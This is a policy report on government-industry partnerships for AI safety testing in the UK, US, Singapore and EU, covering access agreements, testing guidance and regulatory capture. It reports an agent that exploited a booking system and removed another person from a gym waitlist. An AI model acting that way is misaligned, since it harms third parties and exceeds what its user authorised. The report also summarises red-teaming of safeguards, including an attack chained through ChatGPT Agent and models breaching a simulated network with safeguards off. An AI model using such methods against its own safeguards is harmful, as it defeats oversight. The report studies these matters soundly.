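# Public-private partnerships in government AI safety work and their limits

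## What these partnerships are and why governments use them

A public-private partnership in AI safety is a continuing arrangement in which a government and companies share the work of testing AI systems and writing guidance on how to test them. Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on such partnerships. AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that test AI models and research their risks, do much of the government's share of the work. They usually have no power to regulate. The companies include developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), firms that test other organisations' systems, and deployers, which put AI applications into use, often built on another company's model. Companies generally take part by choice.

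One such exchange began in May 2025, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) started trying to break OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse of its products. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models without certain guardrails, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for it. OpenAI also switched off some defences during testing so that AISI could probe others separately. The two teams met about once a week. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its products and monitoring in response. AISI then tested the safeguards again.

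OpenAI got help from specialists in biosecurity and in attacks on AI systems, and it could tell customers that a government had tested its defences. According to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, such work is meant to improve the government's understanding of AI's risks and strengthen security at the leading developers. The public got rather little from this round. OpenAI reports AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger, but AISI's post gives no results.

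Outsiders learned more from a test in late 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, compromised a simulated network in every completed run, although it had no deliberately planted way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre then issued a warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, summarises its advice as being that organisations must reassess their resilience now, which even a firm that has never dealt with OpenAI can do.

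### The public bodies

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) both develops and regulates the digital sector. Companies can take part in Singapore's work on AI testing by joining the AI Verify Foundation, IMDA's non-profit subsidiary. The Singapore AI Safety Institute works on testing methods, often with its counterparts abroad. *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025), a release from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), describes one joint exercise in ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. Its premise was that developers train and test mostly in English, which may leave gaps in the safeguards in other languages.

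The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses it. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The newest name matches an executive order that, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, directs the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the US government. Its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers, testing for risks to national security, and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

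The UK set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government says the institute independently tests leading AI systems before and after deployment, and that companies use the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

### What governments lack

The first reason governments use these partnerships is to get access to models. Only the developer holds a closed model, and the public version refuses many of the requests that testers need to make. A government therefore needs the company's help to test such a model before release or to find out the worst it can do. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and states that developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. Governments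 can test open-weight models without the developer's help because anyone can download them. The US centre has assessed several Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to NIST.

Some governments are short of technical staff. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that also reported departures and the lack of a permanent leader. The centre turned to Scale AI, which makes testing infrastructure for public and private clients, for help building tests. By the company's account in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale knew how to build good tests, while the government knew the risks and could bring people together. Their first joint product, DualChem, is a set of 600 chemistry questions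 whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale has run it on roughly 30 frontier models.

Computing power matters because AI agents, which carry out many-step tasks on their own, can do better with more of it. AISI has found that raising the usual caps on computing power changes both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. A tester on a tight budget can therefore understate what a model can do. Testers can ease this shortage by spending more money or by using less computing power per test. AISI has released a tool that helps with the latter by stopping a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

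The fourth thing is knowledge of how people use AI. Developers and deployers see what users ask for and where products fail, while government testers mostly see models in a laboratory. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the point that current tests often fail to predict real-world performance. Outsiders can learn some of this on their own. AISI, for instance, analysed 177,000 tools for AI agents to learn what tasks the agents perform. But the companies that run a product keep the records of what customers do with it.

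OpenAI argues that frontier AI requires expertise, resources and access "that no state can fully replicate", referring to US states. The company made this argument while asking for a single national regime, so it has a stake in the conclusion. Its point about access is still sound, and it applies to national governments too. A government can hire engineers, rent computers and survey users, but it cannot get access to a closed model without the owner's consent unless a law compels the owner to share it.

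### Purchase, regulation and self-regulation

In procurement, a government specifies a product or service and pays for it. Scale instead built the DualChem test with the centre's involvement under a cooperative research agreement, which lets a federal body and a company do research together. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Such a partnership can lead to procurement later, because a firm that has built the first test this way is well placed to sell the next. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests in any field the government cares about.

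Companies can decline to take part in an AI partnership, but they cannot opt out of binding regulation. The Associated Press story uses car safety as a comparison, where a US federal agency crash-tests vehicles, analyses and publishes the data, and sets national safety standards. In September 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. The US government may have been the reason. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), relaying a Telegraph report, the Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with the British before release, and it dropped the request in October. British testing of American models therefore depended on the companies' consent and, for a time, on the US government's as well.

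Under pure self-regulation, companies write their own rules and check their own compliance. In September 2026, President Trump sought a voluntary safety pact with leading AI companies and asked for "tremendous self-policing." As of early November, his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' follow-through, ABC News reported. A partnership adds testers who work for the public, but how much they add depends on the terms. If the company picks what the government may test and the government publishes nothing, outsiders can hardly tell the arrangement from self-regulation.

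### Four forms of partnership

The work takes four main forms, and a company can take part in more than one of them.

- Joint writing of guidance. Companies help to draft the documents that advise others on how to test AI, in Singapore largely through the AI Verify Foundation. Open consultation lets in a wider circle: with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the US centre invited public comment on draft guidance about measuring how much AI adds to a person's abilities.
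- Matched testing. A public body pairs a deployer with a specialist tester, and the two examine a product in use. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched a pilot of this kind in February 2025.
- Accreditation of private testers. An accrediting body formally recognises that a testing firm is competent. The recognition covers the firm and does not certify any AI system.
- Access agreements. A developer lets a government body test its models, often before release. The US centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

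### Testing a model and testing an application

Model testing examines the general-purpose model itself. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the exercise as a trial of method, not an attempt to produce safety findings. On a set of school mathematics problems, the three results differed by more than five percentage points. The teams compared their code and found that they had extracted answers from the model's output in different ways and allowed different response lengths. After they corrected for this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent. On a reading test, the American team scored the model almost ten points higher than the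 British team did, partly because the Americans had spent more time refining their instructions to the model. Testing guidance settles small choices like these, which can shift a score by several points, so companies have a reason to care who writes the guidance.

Application testing examines a finished product in the setting where people use it. In July 2025 the US centre attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI, the team found two new security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then found a way to exploit them by combining them with an attack on the AI agent itself. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Testing only the underlying model would probably have missed it, because part of the weakness was in the ordinary software around the model.

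Neither kind of test can replace the other. A bank may learn from an application test that its chatbot keeps customers' data private without learning whether the underlying model could help someone break into a power company. The bank has an obvious commercial reason to commission the application test, but hardly any to commission a test of the underlying model.

### The public interest, capture and adoption

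In this report, the public interest means the interest of everyone an AI system affects, including people who neither buy it nor help test it. Examples are a job applicant whose CV an employer's software rejects and the owner of a network that an intruder attacks with AI. The public interest includes the benefits of useful AI as well as protection from harm, so a partnership that held back good products without improving safety would also fail to serve it. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* takes a similar view, saying that evaluation should "instill trust in everyone affected by a given AI system". But trust is a weaker aim than protection, because people can trust a system that harms them.

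Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the public policy that concerns it away from the public interest and towards its own. Industry influence counts as capture only if it has this effect. Scale influenced how the US government tests for chemical risks, and if the test is good, that influence served the public. It would be capture if Scale had led the government to measure what suited AI developers and neglect what endangered everyone else. The government chose the subject, which counts against capture, though this information comes from Scale's own executive.

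Companies can capture a government institute without bribery, even if it isn't a regulator, because the guidance it writes can tilt the rules that others later base on it. They can also influence policy earlier, through agenda-setting, by swaying which risks and questions policymakers take up before anyone drafts a rule. This is hard to detect because a risk that nobody tests for produces no results to dispute. For example, the US centre is directed to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and its remit lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons but not discrimination. Industry may have influenced that omission, but so may the administration's own politics, and the list alone doesn't show which.

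Reducing harm from AI and increasing its adoption are separate goals, but they often support each other. The repairs to ChatGPT Agent protected users and also made the product easier to sell, and OpenAI counts increased adoption among the results of its work with the two governments. DualChem shows how the goals can conflict. The models answered most of the questions they had themselves flagged as potentially dual-use. Stricter refusals would give less help to poisoners but also to honest chemists, who might switch to a competitor's model.

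Governments pursue both goals at once, sometimes in a single programme. Singapore's pilot, according to MDDI, is meant to inform AI governance and grow the market for private testing. In the United States, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, clearly favoured industry when he renamed the safety institute in 2025. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the Department of Commerce's announcement, which also promised that commercial AI would remain secure by the government's national security standards.

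## How companies help write Singapore's testing guidance

Singapore's testing guidance began with AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit that IMDA released for an international pilot in May 2022. IMDA developed it in consultation with companies. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* names, among others, Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which sell AI or the computing behind it, as well as the bank DBS and Singapore Airlines.

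A company runs AI Verify on its own computers. The software performs technical tests on a model, staff record their checks of the company's processes, and the toolkit turns the results into a report, which the company can share with its shareholders. The framework covers 11 principles, including fairness, security and human oversight, but IMDA states that AI Verify "does not set ethical standards" and does not guarantee that a tested system is safe or free of bias. The early toolkit worked on models that classify or predict from tables and images, but could not test generative AI. IMDA extended the framework to generative AI in 2025, according to AI Verify Foundation's *News*.

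### The Foundation and who votes in it

The AI Verify Foundation opened in June 2023 to bring in more outside expertise. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, said that the government could not do the work alone and that the private sector "can participate meaningfully", TechNode Global reported. The Foundation's seven premier members at launch were IMDA itself, Google, IBM, Microsoft, the software firms Red Hat and Salesforce, and Aicadium, an AI company owned by the state investor Temasek. More than 60 general members also joined, including Meta and DBS. Amazon Web Services and Dell became premier members in 2024, when total membership passed 120, according to TechNode Global. A year later it had reached about 200.

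IMDA says premier members "set strategic directions" for AI Verify. Under the AI Verify Foundation's membership charter, each premier member appoints one representative to a governing committee, and these representatives elect the chair. The chair may appoint other people, who attend without a vote. The committee guides strategy and sets the direction of the product roadmap. It aims for consensus, but if it has to vote, each premier representative has one vote, a majority decides, and the chair breaks ties. The committee can make decisions at a meeting only if at least two-thirds of the premier representatives attend.

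With the original seven members, these rules would give companies six votes and IMDA one. Five companies could change the charter against IMDA's wishes, since that takes two-thirds of the premier representatives. But companies have less power than these votes suggest, because IMDA wholly owns the company behind the Foundation, and premier and general members have no legal rights in it, according to AI Verify Foundation's *About the Foundation*. IMDA also publishes its main testing guides, the Starter Kits, under its own name.

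The committee's votes affect the Foundation's software more directly. This software includes Project Moonshot, a free toolkit for testing language models and the applications built on them, which IBM, Singtel, Temasek and the software firm DataRobot helped develop. IMDA is gradually building the methods from its first Starter Kit into Moonshot. A small firm is more likely to run a ready-made test in free software than one it has to build from a written description, so whoever sets the order of work on Moonshot influences which tests firms use.

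General members have no vote under the charter and no automatic seat on the committee. They can contribute code, as can outsiders. Separate agreements set out general members' other benefits and duties, and the charter does not specify a membership fee. The committee's proceedings are confidential unless it decides otherwise, so the public normally can't find out which company argued for what.

Members can also contribute less formally. More than 100 of them attended an event at IMDA about AI agents, where speakers from IBM, the bank OCBC and the consultancy PwC described their experience. IMDA's Wan Sie Lee told them that such exchanges provide "critical inputs" into policy, including the first Starter Kit, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Agentic AI Systems in the Real World*. One takeaway was that any serious use of agents needs a log of every action from the first day. IMDA's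 later kit for agents includes log analysis in its method, but engineers log software routinely, so IMDA may not have got the idea from this event.

Companies have been open about why they take part. At the launch, IBM said it supported AI Verify in its own AI governance platform, and Aicadium said it was committed to developing independent test labs, according to IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*. In AI Verify Foundation's *What Our General Members Say*, the software company Amdocs says it plans to build the toolkit into its services, and another member expects the Foundation's work to cut the time and cost of getting to market. These motives don't make the resulting tests bad, but firms that sell testing benefit from strict guidance, and firms that pay for testing benefit from guidance that is cheap to follow.

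None of the nine premier members announced in 2023 and 2024 was a union, a consumer group or a civil-society organisation. The general membership is more varied and includes the accountancy body ACCA, which mentions the public interest among its reasons for joining, and AVPN, a network that connects funders with social organisations in Asia. IMDA also hears from advocates of social and consumer interests through the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, which discusses the government's broad plans for AI and is separate from the committee that steers the testing tools.

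### The Starter Kit for applications

In late May 2025 IMDA published a draft Starter Kit for testing applications built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists the draft's four risks:

- hallucination, when an application makes up an answer
- undesirable content, such as hateful or illegal text
- disclosure of sensitive data
- vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are inputs that attackers write to get around an application's safeguards.

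Companies had influenced the draft before the public saw it. IMDA drew on industry workshops and its matched-testing pilot, as well as advice from two government agencies with testing experience, the Cyber Security Agency and GovTech, which builds the government's digital services. The Straits Times reported that the public consultation lasted four weeks and ended on 25 June. Anyone could email a comment, but AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* described the purpose as seeking "industry's views".

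Some requests made during the pilot later appeared in policy. Yifan Jia of the testing firm AIDX wanted standards that would make results from different tools and vendors comparable. Miguel Fernandes of Resaro, another testing firm, suggested formal accreditation of vendors. The AI Verify Foundation published both requests and said that it and IMDA would consider them. IMDA later presented the finished kit as a first step towards codifying standards, and in 2026 the Foundation began accrediting testers, with AIDX and Resaro among the first five. Both ideas may well serve the public, since buyers need comparable results to tell good testers from bad ones, but they also helped the firms that proposed them.

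Version 1.0 came out in January 2026 as IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, after IMDA received feedback from more than 60 companies. The main visible change was a fifth risk, bias in decision making. The kit describes two ways to test for it. In parity testing, the tester compares outcomes across groups, such as how often an LLM-based application recommends men and women for a job. In perturbation testing, the tester changes one attribute of a case, such as the applicant's sex, and checks whether the recommendation changes.

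It is unclear whether the consultation led to this addition. An AI Verify Foundation overview of the testing programme that followed the pilot already mentioned unfair treatment of employees, customers and users, but as a consideration for particular uses, not as one of the main risks. The final kit also cites Singapore's Workplace Fairness Act of 2025, so the new law may have contributed.

The acknowledgements give a fair idea of who helped. They list 66 names under industry, 24 individuals and 10 public bodies, but no union or consumer group. The industry names include Meta and Mistral, but most are not large AI developers. The others include banks, a hospital, an airport operator, testing firms and many small software companies. Of the six companies that were premier members at the start, only IBM and Salesforce appear. The list fits better with a kit that reflects the needs of firms that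 buy, build or test applications than with one that the biggest American developers wrote for themselves.

The kit is voluntary, and it gives detailed methods but few pass marks. Each organisation sets its own threshold for each application, and should do so before testing so that the results don't influence the choice. For content such as terrorist material, and for high-stakes topics such as self-harm, the kit calls for zero failures on the chosen set of test prompts. Where no such limit applies, an organisation can compare its application with human performance, an earlier version or the average of similar products. It can also lower the threshold after testing if it has a good reason, such as other safeguards that will catch the errors.

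Companies also supply some of the tests. The kit lists benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) for prompt attacks from Meta, Microsoft, the security firm Lakera and the industry consortium MLCommons. IMDA is building its own benchmarks for Singapore's facts and laws, and for content harmful in the local context. IMDA recommends no ready-made benchmark for bias or data leakage, because both depend heavily on what the application does and what data it can access.

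Some firms face firmer expectations from sector regulators. The kit lists guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator, on what it expects of banks that use AI, and rules under which some medical software counts as a regulated device. If a sector's regulations require a certain level of accuracy, the kit advises organisations to treat that level as a fixed limit.

### The proposed international standard

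Voluntary guidance can become the basis for formal standards. One speaker in Techgoondu's *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, prompt injections* (2025) hoped that industry would help start "soft" standards that formal ones could later build on. Singapore had already proposed a formal standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, through the joint AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It covers benchmarking and red teaming, in which people or other models attack a system to find its weaknesses. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) presented the proposal on 20 April, as the committee met in Singapore with more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts. According to the release, the proposed standard builds on AI Verify and the Starter Kit.

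*ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a proposal that the British standards body BSI published, gives demand from industry, including model developers, as one reason for the standard. Under the proposal, the standard will set no minimum numbers, such as how many prompts a tester must try. Red teaming will cover only attacks through prompts, because governments and industry mainly work that way today. That leaves out data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model to reconstruct its training data.

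The first limit fits poorly with the standard's aim of making results comparable, because one tester could try fifty prompts and another fifty thousand while both follow the standard. But the right number depends on the product, and any fixed minimum might soon be out of date. The second limit is harder to defend on safety grounds, because an attack that few testers look for may still be common or harmful. The best defence is that most deployers use another company's model and have no access to its training data, so they could hardly test for poisoning themselves.

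Because of the timing, people outside the standards bodies had little chance to influence these choices. Voting on the proposal closed on 10 June 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS). That was about ten months before the announcement in Singapore and two weeks before the consultation on the draft Starter Kit ended. Comments on the kit could therefore affect the later drafting of the standard but hardly its original scope. The public could also comment on the proposal itself, at least in Britain, through BSI's website.

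ISO lists the document, which covers systems that take in and produce text, as a technical specification under development. A working group has prepared a draft. A technical specification ranks below a full international standard, and companies don't have to follow either unless a law or contract requires it.

### The Starter Kit for agents

AI agents can use tools, access private data and change things in the outside world, so a test of their final answer can miss much of what they did. In January 2026 Singapore published a governance framework for agents and invited feedback and case studies from anyone interested. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* said that IMDA was also working on guidelines for testing agents.

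The result was a second Starter Kit, which IMDA launched on 14 October 2026. It has four steps, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026): identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and logs, then keep monitoring and retesting. Testers look at which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it respected its permissions. At the launch, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent whose user wanted a place in a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waiting list. Testers who checked only whether the user got the place might have counted this as a success.

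Chee (2026) reported in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* that IMDA consulted government agencies, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and more than 20 deployers and testers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. Large technology companies are more prominent in this account than in the acknowledgements of the first kit. They know a good deal about how agents fail. Chee also noted that Google was among the companies whose agents had hacked other organisations earlier in the year. This gave Google useful evidence to share and a stake in how testers would judge products like its own.

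Press accounts of the launch do not report what changed because of the consultation. IMDA intends to update the kit as it gets feedback and learns of better practices, so companies that use the kit will have further chances to influence it. Ng said the kit and the other measures he announced that day were meant to help organisations "adopt AI with greater confidence".

This kit, like the first, is guidance, but ministers have begun to talk about firmer rules. In September 2026 Teo compared AI with civil aviation, where hundreds or thousands of standards and regulations protect passengers, and said that AI would eventually need "similar set-ups", according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reported that in November Jasmin Lau, another minister in her department, told Parliament that Singapore was developing safeguards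 and standards for agents with industry, regulators and international partners. If some of today's guidance ends up in regulation, the companies that helped draft it will have influenced the law before Parliament debates it.

### How the EU drafted its code

The European Union also brought companies into the drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, but independent experts appointed by the European Commission chaired the working groups and wrote the text. About a thousand participants could comment, including companies, academics, civil-society groups and rightsholders. The Commission published three drafts before the final version of July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

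Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in 2025 that this gave the providers privileged access while other participants had far fewer ways to be heard. Civil-society groups also objected when the third draft stopped requiring providers of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination and listed it as optional instead. Meta refused to sign the final code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

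Complaints from both sides don't prove that the Commission struck the right balance, but its process let anyone compare the successive drafts, see that discrimination had moved, and object before the text was final. In Singapore, readers can compare the draft and final versions of the first Starter Kit and see that bias moved the other way, from outside the main list onto it, but they had no intermediate draft to respond to. The EU's process was slower, taking most of a year, and more was at stake because the code was tied to binding law.

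### Workable tests and missing ones

Companies know how their products fail, which is the best argument for letting them help draft the guidance. Singapore Airlines, for example, let Resaro test a search assistant that answers questions from a collection of documents. Together with IMDA, the two companies developed a way to check the answers for factual accuracy that combines several automatic measures with expert review. The method is included in the Starter Kit for other firms to use. Officials could not easily have developed it without a working product to try it on.

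Companies' involvement probably helps uptake too. The kit is voluntary, and firms are more likely to use it if it fits the way they already work. Amdocs's plan to build AI Verify into its services could bring the toolkit to customers who would never have looked for it. But there is little evidence on uptake. The Foundation's membership has more than tripled since 2023, which shows interest in the work but not how many members test their products or fix the problems they find.

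Tests that firms can easily run may crowd out tests that the public needs. The clearest example is the proposed standard, which limits red teaming to what testers already do. The Starter Kit advises comparing an application with similar products, so an average one could pass even if every product on the market is poor. On the other hand, IMDA added bias to the list even though it had no ready-made benchmark to recommend. Yet the kit leaves each organisation to define fairness for its own use, and a company and a rejected job applicant are most likely to disagree about that definition.

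Pass marks raise the same problem, because they depend on how much harm people are willing to accept as well as on technical knowledge. Litmus, a testing service that GovTech runs for government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95 per cent safe responses. If an agency ran them all, its chatbot could give 80 unsafe answers and still pass, although GovTech would investigate even a single failure in a high-stakes case. GovTech reasons that most users mean no harm and that no application can resist every attack. A 95 per cent pass mark may be sensible for a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits, but the kit gives immigration screening as an example of where made-up answers could do real harm. Applicants have the most to lose from an immigration screening tool's errors, yet under the kit the organisation that runs the tool decides how many are acceptable.

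## How Singapore pairs companies with private testers

Deployers had even more freedom in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation ran from February to May 2025. Each deployer chose which risks mattered for its product, and an outside firm then tested the product for some of them. IMDA and the Foundation introduced companies to each other, set the ground rules and published what they learned about testing, but they did not ask how the products had performed.

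### The pilot

Seventeen deployers and 16 testing firms took part in the pilot, and the products came from ten industries, including banking, healthcare and technology. According to the AI Verify Foundation's report, about half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore and the rest came from eight other jurisdictions, including Taiwan, Germany and the United States. Five products, including Changi Airport's chatbot for travellers, served customers or the public. The other 12 were for staff, and one of these was a tool at Changi General Hospital that summarises medical reports. Nine products were fully live, seven were in a trial or limited release, and one was still in testing.

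The pilot had five ground rules:

- The product had to use a large language model or a similar model that also handles images or sound.
- It had to be live or meant to go live, so experiments did not qualify.
- The work had to consist of technical tests, not checks of a company's procedures.
- The tester had to examine the whole application and not only the model underneath.
- The tester could not be the organisation that had built or deployed the product.

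Some deployers and testers had already found each other, and the Foundation matched others. Two deployers worked with two testing firms each. PRISM Eval attacked Changi Airport's chatbot with thousands of prompts designed to draw out harmful content. Guardrails AI simulated many kinds of traveller to see whether the chatbot made up answers, produced toxic text or refused reasonable questions.

Most tests were much smaller. Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, a good part of it on deciding what to test, and most testers used a few hundred test cases. That is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. If a failure occurs at random 0.01 per cent of the time, a tester needs about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI put the number at about 10,000 in a guest article in the pilot report, but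 that many prompts gives only a 63 per cent chance, and 300 prompts give about 3 per cent. Testers can improve these odds by aiming at likely weak points, as PRISM Eval did.

The Foundation was open about its commercial aims. It believed generative AI could greatly benefit society and the economy "if it is adopted at scale", but that organisations such as hospitals and banks would need more reliable products before adopting it. It wanted the pilot to produce material for future testing standards, the foundations of "a viable assurance market", and ideas for test software, including its own Moonshot toolkit.

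These aims can serve the public, as when a hospital protects its patients by waiting for a reliable summary tool before adopting one. But none of the three target outcomes was a reduction in harm, or even a count of faults found and fixed.

### How deployers chose the risks

Some pairs began with a long list of AI risks, often linked to regulations, and rated how much each one mattered for the product. PwC and the bank Standard Chartered did this for a tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients. Other pairs began with the concerns of the deployer and the people its product affected, and turned to the official lists later. The Foundation found the second approach quicker but warned that a company might later have to justify its choices.

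Each deployer named its most important risks, and the pairs then tested some of them. The pilot report gives these figures:

| Risk | Products tested for it | High priority but not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate, incomplete or unstable answers | 15 | 2 |
| Breach of rules that apply to the particular use | 9 | 2 |
| Unsafe content | 9 | 1 |
| Damage to reputation | 5 | 3 |
| Unfair bias | 5 | 2 |
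| Weak security | 3 | 3 |
| Inappropriate disclosure of data | 3 | 1 |
| Too little transparency for users | 1 | 1 |

The right-hand column follows the order in which the chart prints its figures, so the match to each risk is very likely but not certain. It is clear that deployers named 65 high priorities in total and left 15 of them untested. Security seems to have fared worst, with as many products left untested as tested. The short timetable probably explains some of the gaps, and in five cases the pairs reported that confidentiality, privacy or security limits had hindered testing.

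The ranking mostly reflects the kinds of product that companies brought. Fifteen of the 17 products summarised text, so unsurprisingly 15 tests looked at accuracy. Only one product screened job candidates, so five tests for bias are not obviously too few. The figures do not show which risks cause the most harm or which tests the products failed most often. The companies also volunteered, so they may well take testing more seriously than most.

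The ranking shows that the companies' own concerns counted, since as many tests addressed damage to their reputation as addressed unfair bias, which harms other people. The Foundation advised deployers to consult subject experts early, as Changi General Hospital did with a doctor. A doctor can speak for patients to some extent, but it is less clear who spoke for job applicants.

Letting deployers choose what to test also has an advantage, because they know where their products will be used. Checkmate, which runs a service for checking suspected scams, worried that attackers would trick the service into labelling fraudulent messages as genuine. Fourtitude was building a customer service chatbot for Malaysia and worried about offending religious, cultural and racial sensitivities. When it later tested another chatbot with Dynamo AI, the two firms added royalty and politics to the list, according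 to AI Verify Foundation's *AI assurance reflections, insights and readiness for 2026* (2025). A standard set of test questions written in another country would be unlikely to cover sensitivities about Malaysian royalty.

### The sandbox

On 7 July 2025 IMDA and the Foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). Md Nur, in *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them*, starts the count in February 2025, so the total appears to include the pilot's 17 applications. The 13 pairs that presented their work in May 2026 would account for the rest.

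Some of the newer products are used by vulnerable people or for decisions with serious consequences. MangaChat is a chatbot that gives children and young people early emotional support. Changi General Hospital returned with a chatbot that junior doctors can ask about diagnosis and drug doses. Two recruitment businesses, impress.ai and Jobstreet, also had products tested.

Thirteen new applications in about ten months is a small number, but the sandbox is not meant to check every product on the market. The entry rules in IMDA's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) require each application to add something new to what IMDA and the Foundation know about testing. In July 2025 that could mean an AI agent, a risk such as data disclosure, or an industry that the pilot had not covered. The rule makes each test more informative, but a company with an ordinary chatbot might not get in, even if its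 customers badly need the chatbot tested.

A "sandbox" is often a scheme in which a regulator relaxes its rules for companies that take part. In *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives*, Andrews cites a US Senate bill that offers participants exceptions from federal regulations. Singapore's sandbox offers no exceptions and, according to the AI Verify Foundation, no regulatory approval. Deployers get guidance, introductions to testers and a chance to present their work, while testers get to try their methods on real products and meet possible customers.

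A deployer applies, meets suitable testers and picks one after commercial discussions. The two then have three months to finish the tests and write a case study for publication. They can depart from IMDA's Starter Kit, but IMDA wants to know which parts they considered irrelevant and why. This gives IMDA useful criticism from people who have tried the guidance on a real product.

IMDA charges nothing for its help, but testers may charge for theirs, and IMDA expected this particularly from firms that had already done one free test. In 2025 it was working towards a subsidy, paid to the deployer, that would cover part of the fee. One criterion would be whether the testing took place in Singapore, which fits the aim of building a local market. The subsidy could also bring in smaller companies. In the pilot report, Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval complained about the cost and complexity of testing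 for those without "deep LLM expertise or large security budgets".

### What the government does not see

IMDA and the Foundation "sought no access to the actual results" of the pilot's tests. IMDA takes the same approach in the sandbox, where results stay between the deployer and the tester unless one of them asks to share them and IMDA or another regulator agrees to receive them. Singapore's other regulators can join a test, at least as observers, unless a participant objects. The published case study covers the product's design, the risks, the test methods, the thresholds for a good or bad result and the difficulties along the way, but it does not have to include any scores.

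The best reason for these rules is that companies take part by choice. Suppose a bank tests an AI tool and learns that it gives clients unsuitable investment advice. If the financial regulator were watching, the bank would have handed over evidence against itself, and its lawyers would probably have advised it to choose an easier test or not take part. Confidentiality lets the bank look for serious faults. It also reassures testers, some of whom worried during the pilot about revealing too much of their methods. The Foundation considered these worries when writing its report.

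In return, the government gets methods that other organisations can copy. Changi General Hospital's tool reads medical reports, extracts the key facts and recommends how often a patient should come back for checks. The tester, Softserve, added two tests to the obvious one of comparing the final recommendation with a doctor's. It compared the extracted facts with a correct list, then ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline and compared the outcome with the tool's recommendation. If a recommendation is wrong, the hospital can tell whether the tool misread the report or misapplied the guideline. Another hospital could use this approach without knowing how often Changi's tool was wrong.

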